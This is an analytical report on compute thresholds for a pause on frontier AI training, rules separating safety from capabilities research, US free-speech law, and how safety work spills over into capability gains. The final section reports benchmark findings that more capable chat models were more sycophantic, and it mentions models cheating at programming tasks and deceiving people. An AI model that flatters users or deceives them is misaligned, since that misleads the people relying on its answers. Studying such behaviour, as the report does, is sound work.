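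Suppose a lab uses a teacher model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a new student model with 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, the new run falls in the middle tier, so the lab can ask for approval. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be about a hundred times the limit. But counting the teacher in full would be absurd in some cases, because someone who trained a tiny model on a public dataset written by a frontier model would have all 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP added to their total.

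A workable compromise would be to count the compute used to generate the training data toward the run's limit, and to require developers to disclose which model they used. The inspectors MIRI proposes would see the training data anyway, and could refuse a run that was mainly a way to copy a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Labs often train a separate reward model to score the main model's answers. Epoch AI notes that regulators don't count the compute used for these reward models, although the quality of the scores largely determines what the main model learns. Under MIRI's definition, training the reward model would count as a separate run with its own limit.

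Measurement error is a smaller worry than an omitted teacher. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the EU accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which developers can base on either chip use or the model's design. MIRI's tiers are at least ten times apart, so an error of that size would seldom change a run's tier. The draft also prevents labs from undercounting operations done at lower precision. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, and a lab might want to count each of those operations as only part of one. Developers must instead use either the total number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

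### The same fine-tuning run under different rules

Suppose that a model took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and someone now fine-tunes it with another 10<sup>24</sup>.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones if training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. Companies that can't find out or estimate the original figure can use fixed thresholds instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

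The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, anything the developer later does to its model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information, also uses a running total. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A commenter on MIRI's post cited this figure and the EU's to warn that MIRI's limits were far below anything regulators now consider frontier.

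| Rule | Amount that counts | Verdict on the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on any single run | 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed, exactly at the limit |
| MIRI's draft | 10<sup>24</sup> of post-training | Banned, at ten times the limit |
| An imaginary limit of 10<sup>24</sup> on everything behind a model | 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Banned, as is any further training of this model |
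| EU, if an outside company does it | 1% of the original compute | Allowed, and the company doesn't become a provider |
| EU, if the original developer does it | 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Allowed, under the duties the developer already has |
| California's SB 53 | 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Allowed, with the duties for frontier models |

The EU's one-third test makes sense for paperwork, since a company that changes a model slightly shouldn't have to document the whole model again. It would work badly as a limit during a pause, because the more compute went into the original model, the more fine-tuning it would allow. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the allowance would be 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, over 30 times what MIRI would let anyone use to train an entire new model. The test would also exempt the original developer, which is usually the lab that has promised to pause.

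A running total of training compute has the opposite weakness, because once a model is over the threshold, further training barely changes the figure, however much the model improves. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, yet o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Some of that rise came from using more compute to answer each question. If a pause allows old models to stay in use, it needs a limit on new training, counted from zero on the day the pause begins.

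### How much a few chips can do

At 40% of their peak speed, eight H100s do about 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which gives the running times below.

| Total FLOP | 8 H100s | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 4 days | 2 days | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 36 days | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 year | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 years | 5 years | 29 days |

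MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s in one place without declaring them. Training a new model up to the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit on those chips would take about five years, or two if they ran at full speed, as MIRI assumes. The chip limit therefore protects the ban on large runs fairly well, but it protects the post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP much less, because the same chips could reach that in six months. A group that started with a strong open model could break the post-training limit without owning any chips it had to declare. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of this size.

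Small clusters can also produce better training methods. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half needed no more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Measured by hardware instead, about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s have.

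The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is on the list. Its inventors used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. Eight H100s could repeat all their experiments in three and a half hours.

MIRI's FLOP tiers alone would not have stopped much of this work. In Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total, and none took more than 10<sup>24</sup>. Most papers describe several training runs, so the individual runs were smaller still. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could test without training a whole model. Some of those nine needed a lot of chips for a short time. One method of spreading training across machines used as much computing power as nearly 500 H100s, so it would have exceeded the limit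 on undeclared clusters despite staying under the FLOP limit.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This conclusion supports the position of an institute that also wants to restrict research, but the table it is based on is public and easy to check.

The main gap in Barnett's analysis is that papers seldom report failed experiments, so finding these methods took more compute than the papers show. But the researchers who found them had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so they would probably have managed with less under a limit. Barnett also looked only at pretraining methods in open models, and closed labs may use much more compute to develop theirs.

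The requirements are also growing. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. All seven that used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP date from 2022 or later. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028, and limits like MIRI's would then hinder the development of a typical new method. But the trend measures how much compute researchers chose to use, and is weak evidence of the least they could have used.

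### Gains that only large runs reveal

Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight. To estimate how much individual innovations contributed, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and the share saved was about the same at every size tested.

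The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a low level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to a training run of about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, typical for a notable model in 2023, gives an efficiency gain of around 350 times.

The other large gain came from correcting how labs divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that labs should use much more data than OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020. The correction hardly matters in small runs but matters more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues could account for nearly 12 doublings of efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and the two large gains supplied more than ten of them.

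They infer that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, since an important idea may look unimpressive in a small test. The 2020 mistake supports this inference, because later researchers traced it partly to the small size of OpenAI's experiments. The transformer is a partial counterexample, because its inventors could tell from tests on eight chips that it was better, though not by how much.

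The largest model in the researchers' own experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large modern one, so their figures for 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP depend on a long extrapolation. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the key assumption by 25% either way. They did not test improvements in training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

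The two papers' findings are largely compatible when applied to a paused lab. Small runs are enough to produce a long list of promising methods, but not to find out which of them work in a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail at scale. A six-week pause on large runs barely delays testing at scale. A pause of several years would hold the lab back more, because it would accumulate methods it couldn't test at that scale.

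### Lowering the limits as methods improve

A fixed FLOP limit gets looser every year. By one widely used estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold annually. To hold capability steady, a limit that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to follow

limit after *t* years = 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>

The ban's threshold would fall to about 10<sup>23</sup> after two years and 10<sup>22</sup> after a little over four, when the ban would cover everything in MIRI's middle tier. The limit on undeclared chips would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to fewer than two in two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those computers. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research too.

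Individual models can beat the average. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had released a few months earlier, took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. If they are even roughly right, a limit set at the compute Meta used would have allowed DeepSeek a run several times larger than the one it needed.

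The threefold estimate may be too high for small runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, algorithms had become perhaps 20 times as efficient in a decade, improving more slowly than chips. At about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figures imply a gain of 2.1 times a year, which would lengthen the fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to about six years. But MIRI thinks recent progress has been much faster than threefold a year.

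Progress is also uneven. If most of it comes from a few large jumps, a schedule of equal yearly cuts would be stricter than necessary for long periods and then suddenly too loose. It seems better to let someone adjust the limit in response to evidence. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it. The staff would also test models from the middle tier to see whether the same amount of compute was producing more capable models. The list of approved techniques should reduce how quickly the limit has to fall, because it keeps new methods out of any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

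Below some level, a limit on training compute can't be enforced. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a little over a day of running one H100 at full speed, might be enough for superintelligence. Few researchers would make that claim. But if it were true, no limit on training runs could be enforced tightly enough to help, and the commenter advised finding a plan that never requires enforcing one.

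Limits that only trigger disclosure may instead have to rise over time. Erben and colleagues want the EU to use its threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the threshold would have to rise as labs spend more on training. A country that copied the EU's number into the terms of a pause would also copy a review process designed for a different purpose.

### Universities and small firms

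The European Commission had to consider the burden on universities when it set its lowest threshold, above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose. It first proposed a lower figure, then settled on 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. In a footnote to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it explains that several models below that level came from academic groups and non-profits doing research, and that the law wasn't meant for them.

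MIRI's middle tier starts ten times lower. A university that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, at a cost of perhaps $20,000 on MIRI's figures, would need signatures from American and Chinese inspectors. It could use only approved techniques, so it could not test new training methods at that size, though academics often train models for that purpose.

Much academic work would still fall below the limit. Barnett attributes seven of the 36 innovations to academic researchers, and six of those used less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The seventh, a study of training data, used 1.25 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. One of the six needed computing power equal to about 400 H100s, so it would have had to run in a declared facility.

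The limits would barely affect small firms that adapt models for their own use. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment that the model reads). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of the free allowance. A firm would need to fine-tune the same model on 24 billion tokens to reach the middle tier. The limits would be much harder on start-ups that train their own models from scratch, since they would face the same inspections as a large lab but have far fewer staff to handle them.

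MIRI's draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, including for some supervised runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. These exemptions would help a hospital or a carmaker more than a computer science department, whose work is more general.

A treaty has to cover everybody, because a dangerous model could come from anywhere. A domestic pause could apply only to companies that have already trained a frontier model, and exempt universities and start-ups. Epoch AI mentions regulating organisations instead of models as one way to avoid arguments about which compute counts. A domestic pause limited to these companies would also have to cover experiments that a paused lab pays for or directs elsewhere, or the lab could move its small runs to a university.

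## Writing a rule that separates safety research from capabilities research

Limits on training runs still allow most small experiments, so a pause meant to slow research also needs a rule about the research itself. A rule that only says capabilities research must stop and safety research may continue is too vague to enforce. For example, if a lab trains a model to admit when it doesn't know something, the model becomes safer and more useful to customers, and the lab learns how to shape a model's behaviour in general. Two honest inspectors could disagree about whether this was safety or capabilities research.

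The proposals for drawing the line differ mainly in how they treat work that nobody is sure about.

### Counting everything, then making exceptions

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, November 2026) proposes a standard definition for laws or voluntary commitments that limit the compute a company spends on improving its models. The definition has three aims.

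1. A large cut in the compute spent on capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially.
2. The cut should still slow progress if companies change or relabel their work to escape the definition.
3. Reasonable experts should largely agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much that activity helps capabilities.

A definition that covered only training runs for models due for release would fail the first aim, because a lab could move its chips to experiments and lose little. The second aim addresses a lab that builds practice tasks to make its model better at programming but labels the work a study of how models cheat at programming. The third lets an auditor rule on a job without first settling a scientific dispute about what it will lead to.

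Counting everything an AI company does would be a very simple definition that meets all three aims. Westover and Sheffield want a more complicated one because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude several kinds of work from the total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They say that if these two exclusions caused too many disputes, dropping one or both would make the definition easier to apply. Without either, the total would include almost everything except serving outsiders, and the rule would be close to the AI Futures Project's stopgap of spending all compute on external inference.

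A sensible reading of "narrow" is that the work must benefit only one safety measure or one product. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents would qualify, but a training method that makes models follow any instruction more faithfully would not, even if its inventors cared only about safety.

Westover and Sheffield consider it infeasible to measure whether an activity will improve capabilities, and they don't claim to do so. They would much rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. This preference makes sense because labs will read the rule before they plan their research. If the rule wrongly includes a harmless project, the harm is roughly limited to that project, but if it wrongly exempts a useful kind of capabilities research, every lab can do more of that kind.

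They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so it matters little how the definition classifies it.

### Judging work by its effect

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a project counts toward the cap if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports this work. AI classifiers and people would together decide which of a company's computing jobs count.

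Companies' accounts have a separate line for safeguard classifiers, the models that check customer traffic for misuse. Another line covers internal inference, which includes evaluations, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Companies would divide this line into capabilities and safety.

The category definitions are looser than the general definition. Research counts as non-capabilities work if its effects on capabilities are "minimal", and internal inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" effects on capabilities. A project that helps capabilities slightly is therefore capabilities research under the general definition but could be exempt under the category definitions. Anyone using the proposal in a contract would have to choose one version, and that choice could decide how to classify much of a lab's safety research. Dean and Larsen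 say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

To discourage mislabelling, they want each company to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects with every report, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If 5% of the compute reported as non-capabilities went to mislabelled work, the chance of selecting some of that work at least once would be 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%. At 1%, the chance would be 26% per report and about 84% over six reports, which might come every two weeks. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled work from the company's own description.

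### Restricting a list of research topics

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts from the opposite end and leaves research free unless it falls within a restricted category. The restricted categories are:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the treaty's compute limits
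- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would be "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each country, would sort restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which would have to stop. The draft doesn't list which topics belong in each class. In the later paper on verification, Scher also leaves open what governments should ban.

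The ban covers support for the research as well as the research itself, so countries may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. Scher and colleagues drafted it this broadly with cross-border projects in mind, such as one where a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

The treaty's text restricts significant or dramatic improvements, but its commentary says the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. A method that made training 5% more efficient would probably be legal under the text but banned under the commentary. Fifteen such methods would double efficiency if their gains multiplied (1.05<sup>15</sup> ≈ 2.1), even though no single one was dramatic.

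IFP's plan to act only against specified kinds of automated AI research would also need a list. With a list, researchers know clearly what they may not do, but new kinds of research always appear before the list covers them. The treaty allows for this by letting the Research Controls division change the categories as conditions change. Under Westover and Sheffield's approach, a new kind of research would probably be restricted until somebody showed that it belonged in an exempt category.

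### Nine projects under the three rules

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a rule's general wording. The other verdicts follow from a category or example named in the rule. "Counts" means that the project's compute is included in the lab's capabilities total.

| Project | Westover and Sheffield | Dean and Larsen | Treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study on a frozen model | Exempt* | Exempt if it barely helps capabilities* | Free* |
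| Fine-tuning a model to test for a dangerous ability | Exempt if the lab never reuses the tuned model* | Testing exempt, fine-tuning counts* | Free if the methods are known* |
| Training a classifier to catch misuse | Exempt* | Exempt* | Free* |
| Reinforcement learning for honesty | Counts* | Counts* | Free if the methods are known* |
| A more efficient optimiser, tested on a small model | Counts, but too small to matter* | Counts | Restricted if the saving is dramatic |
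| Fine-tuning for one product | Exempt | Exempt if the gain stays in the product* | Free |
| Filtering pretraining data for quality | Counts* | Counts | Unclear* |
| A method for training across many small sites | Counts* | Counts* | Restricted |
| Coding agents repairing training software | Counts* | Counts | Free unless they improve the method* |

The misuse classifier is the easiest case because it is a separate model with one purpose, and improving it does little for the model it guards. The frozen-model study is nearly as easy, since nobody changes the model's weights. But Dean and Larsen's test leaves some doubt about the study, because a finding about why a model reasons badly could help the lab train a better one.

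Testing a model for dangerous abilities often requires fine-tuning, because a model may have an ability that it doesn't show without further training. To find out whether its model could help design a virus, a lab may have to train a copy to try, which deliberately makes the copy more capable than the original. This looks like a narrow safety activity if the lab deletes the copy and excludes the fine-tuning data from other training, but if the lab keeps the data, it has begun making its next model better at biology.

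Honesty training is the hardest project to classify. A lab would apply it to the model that customers and staff use, and the technique for rewarding honest answers may work just as well for rewarding correct ones. A model that stops bluffing is also a better research assistant. Earlier safety training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improved products, so Westover and Sheffield, who prefer to overcount, would probably count this project as capabilities research. The treaty is more lenient because it restricts new training methods but not ordinary uses of old ones, though a large run would still need approval under its FLOP limits.

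An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and developing a more efficient one is plainly capabilities research. Neither of the compute-based rules would do much to stop a small test of a new optimiser, because the lab could run it within its compute ration. The treaty can forbid the work outright if it would save enough compute, but perhaps nobody will know how much it saves until the experiment is over.

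If the rule keeps an exemption for product development, the exemption should probably exclude coding and research assistants by name. A lab that develops a coding agent for customers can also use it to automate its own research, a risk that a product for sorting invoices doesn't seem to pose.

It is unclear whether the treaty allows data filtering, because its list refers to training methods and doesn't mention data. Scher's verification paper includes checks for prohibited improvements in training data, which suggests that the treaty needs another category.

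### Sorting by purpose, method, output or compute

An inspector can classify a project by its purpose, its methods, its output, or the amount of compute it uses. Each of these tests misclassifies some of the nine projects.

The most natural test is the purpose of the research, which Anthropic's 14-day wait relies on. It is also the easiest test to cheat, because a lab can write a safety rationale for almost any experiment. Even a truthful rationale doesn't rule out capability gains, since a researcher who wants only to make models honest can still make them more useful. Chemical weapons law also relies on purpose, but the purpose of a tonne of nerve agent is easier to infer than the purpose of a reinforcement learning run.

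Sorting research by method avoids arguments about motives. Scher suggests having an AI system review all the code at high-risk organisations and report, for example, that a program contains a novel training algorithm, without showing the code to foreign inspectors. This would flag the new optimiser, but also a new algorithm whose only use was to make models easier to control. It would miss a lab that used an old algorithm with much better data. Honesty training and training for higher scores on mathematics problems can share nearly all their code and differ only in what earns a reward.

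An output test classifies a project by what it produces. A study that produces a report and no new weights can still advance capabilities, though it seems safer than one that produces a stronger model. The report can contain the idea that makes the next model stronger, and people can get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools and instructions. An inspector who approves an interpretability study also can't know whether the training team will later use its main finding.

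Compute is the easiest of the four to measure. Sorting projects by compute means ignoring small jobs, which Westover and Sheffield are willing to do. A project on eight H100s uses only 0.008% of a lab's 100,000 chips, but about half the innovations in Barnett's study needed less computing power than eight H100s provide.

A large job may also be harmless, since monitoring a model for misuse can take a lot of compute. Even for training runs, compute is a worse guide to a model's ability than it used to be. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but methods such as distillation have since weakened the link between compute and ability.

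A rule could combine the tests so that each makes up for some of the others' failures. All compute would count as capabilities unless the lab registered the job under an exempt heading beforehand. The weights, code and data from an exempt job would have to stay out of the training of later models. The lab could later use any of them by adding the job's compute to that month's capabilities total. The frozen-model study, the misuse classifier and the invoice product would normally qualify, but honesty training wouldn't, because the lab would want to reuse the results. The rule still couldn't stop researchers from using what they remembered from exempt experiments in later work.

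### The objection that no regulator can draw this line

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why regulators would find it "very difficult" to draw the line between safety and capabilities research. Companies know much more about their research than a regulator does, and most research will probably be a mixture of the two. Auditors with better access would help with the first problem but not much with the second, because even an auditor who knew everything about the honesty project would find that it advanced both safety and capabilities.

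Westover and Sheffield's approach suggests a way to regulate projects without knowing what each will lead to. If the written line between safety and capabilities research only has to be predictable and strict, a regulator just needs to know which side a project falls on, and it can count doubtful cases as capabilities.

Governments already classify research when money depends on the answer. *Definitions of Research and Development*, from the US agency NCSES, compiles the definitions used in federal procurement, tax and accounting guidance, and surveys. It includes definitions from the international Frascati Manual, which divides research and development into basic research, applied research and experimental development. Companies have an incentive to stretch such definitions, but governments still use them. This is only a partial precedent, because a tax official decides whether something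 is research at all, which is easier than deciding whether it will help build a stronger AI model.

How much harm a strict line does depends on whether the rule caps capabilities research or bans it. Under a compute cap, a lab can still run an honesty project that an auditor has classed as capabilities research, as long as it fits within the ration. After reallocation, Dean and Larsen's imaginary lab spends 20% of its compute on capabilities and 11% on other research. If a strict auditor reclassified projects using 3 of those 11 percentage points as capabilities research, the lab could keep them and have 17 points left for other capabilities work. But it might drop them instead, since other uses of the ration could earn more money. Under a total ban on capabilities research, the honesty project would have to stop.

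A rough definition therefore works much better for a cap than for a ban. A ban needs either a more careful definition or a middle category, like the treaty's controlled research, in which projects that are hard to classify can continue under monitoring.

Gan's economic model gives some support to fixing the shares early. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing to the shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. If safety research often does so in practice, that is another reason to keep mixed work out of the safety share.

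The AI Futures Project suggests a publication requirement that would avoid most of the need to separate safety research from capabilities research. Each company would use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and publish the results and code by default. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with all its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities research, and could later rise to 25%. Companies could withhold some pre-approved code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions.

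The project considers another scheme competitive with this one. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much a company could gain by using the findings in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum to account for these gains.

A publication rule gives companies a good reason not to hide capabilities research in the safety budget, but it may also exclude useful safety work. Tan, a researcher who writes about alignment, guessed in May 2026 that labs probably have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to post-training secrets. If so, the rule would exclude some of the research most relevant to real models. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem, since companies that had to publish everything might keep their production code out of safety experiments. Published capabilities advances would also help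 every lab, which would work against a policy meant to slow them all down.

The strict line seems better for a voluntary cap that has to start soon. It will misclassify some good safety research, so the terms should let a lab appeal to an outside auditor. A rough line is much harder to defend for a ban backed by criminal penalties.

### Free speech and secret research in American law

A lab that voluntarily accepts a definition raises no free-speech problem, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A statute could raise one, and American courts have not settled some of the most relevant questions.

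The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the Act, information about making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material is restricted from the moment it exists, unless the government clears it for publication. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A private physicist can therefore create restricted data without ever seeing a government document. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

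Officials have also used export rules to control research. According to Scher and colleagues, the State Department's arms regulations held back private work on cryptography until 1996 by classifying cryptography as a military article. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though the government may still regulate what the code does. The ruling is relevant to a rule on AI research because so much of that research consists of code.

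Other laws apply only in particular situations. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions, and it has issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. A lab could avoid this by not applying for patents. The "deemed export" rule requires an American organisation to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. Since AI labs employ many foreign researchers, the government could use this rule to restrict who works on a project, but an all-American team could continue.

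The compute-based rules are probably the easiest to defend in court. They limit what a company does with its chips and leave its researchers free to write, teach and publish. A company might argue that running an experiment is part of free inquiry, but the government would have a stronger case than if it tried to suppress a paper.

The draft treaty would be more exposed to a constitutional challenge, because it forbids teaching and publishing banned research. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, and a treaty doesn't free the government from the Constitution. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting the publication and funding of dangerous research. In the United States, restricting funding would be easier, since the government has wide discretion over which research it pays for. The AI Futures Project's plan could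 be challenged for forcing companies to speak, because it would make them publish research code. That goes well beyond the financial facts companies already have to publish, and it could also destroy trade secrets.

A rule with criminal penalties would need clearer wording. American law requires a criminal statute to give fair notice of what it forbids, and a researcher may not be able to tell whether an experiment would "materially advance toward ASI". Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The penalties would probably also deter some legal safety research, because people would avoid anything close to the boundary.

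The treaty would let researchers ask its Research Controls division to rule on where the boundary lies, much as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets in the United States. A domestic law would need a similar office with technical staff and a deadline for replies, because a safety researcher who risks prosecution will probably wait for an answer before starting an experiment.

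## Handling safety research that also improves capabilities

Some research improves both safety and capabilities, so no rule can sort every project into one category or the other. Gan calls the capability gain from this dual-use research a spillover. A lab could spend a whole pause on dual-use research, keep every promise it made, and end the pause with the means to train a much stronger model.

### How safety work strengthens models

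The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compare two of the system's attempts at a task and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the system to do whatever the reward model scores highly. The researchers had safety in mind, since a system can do harm while scoring perfectly on a badly specified goal.

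In 2022, OpenAI used the method on GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

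Training on people's preferences rewards competence along with good behaviour, because people prefer right answers to wrong ones. This feedback may only have taught InstructGPT to apply knowledge that GPT-3 mostly had already, but it greatly changed what the model could do for its users, which is what matters for a pause. Labs now use similar methods, with an automatic grader in place of the reward model, to train models on mathematics and programming.

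Interpretability research can lead to better model designs and better training. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Later that year, a team led from Stanford used tests based on induction heads to find out why an alternative to the transformer was worse at language, and designed an improved version called H3. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, researchers can also use interpretability to diagnose failures of human-feedback training and suggest improvements.

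Tests built for safety research can also serve capabilities research. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was designed to be hard enough for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Labs now use it to show how well their models perform. Tests of dangerous abilities can help capabilities research even more directly. A lab that builds 500 automatically scored hacking exercises to find out whether a model is dangerous can also train its next model on them.

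If scalable oversight succeeds, it could also improve capabilities a lot. In *evhub's shortform*, Evan Hubinger describes its goal as getting models to produce the truth even when no human knows it or can check it. A lab that could do this could also train models on problems too hard for any human to grade.

An AI system that can do safety research can probably do capabilities research too. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety, proposing and testing their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time (five to seven days). The test was small, with only two people and one problem, but IFP cites it as evidence that AI is getting better at choosing which experiments to run, one of the two main skills needed to automate AI research in general.

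Automated researchers may even help capabilities more than safety. One of Hubinger's commenters points out that AI is improving fastest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to check whether a model has stopped deceiving people than whether a new training method saves compute, which is fairly easy, so an automated researcher will have had less practice at detecting deception.

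### How closely safety scores followed capability in 2024

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 capability tests into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the models rank in the same order on both, and −100% means the order is reversed.

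Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlated with them about as strongly was hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
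| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for oversight research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two models people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Reliance on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text adventures | −49.9% |
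| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A higher score means a safer model in every row, so the last row shows that more capable models were more sycophantic. On the first six benchmarks, a lab could have trained a larger model, done no safety work and still reported progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

The study compared different models and found that stronger ones scored higher on many safety tests. It didn't apply a safety method to one model and measure the change in its general ability, so it doesn't prove that safety research makes models stronger. For example, a narrow fix might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without improving anything else. The models tested are also old by now, so the exact figures are out of date.

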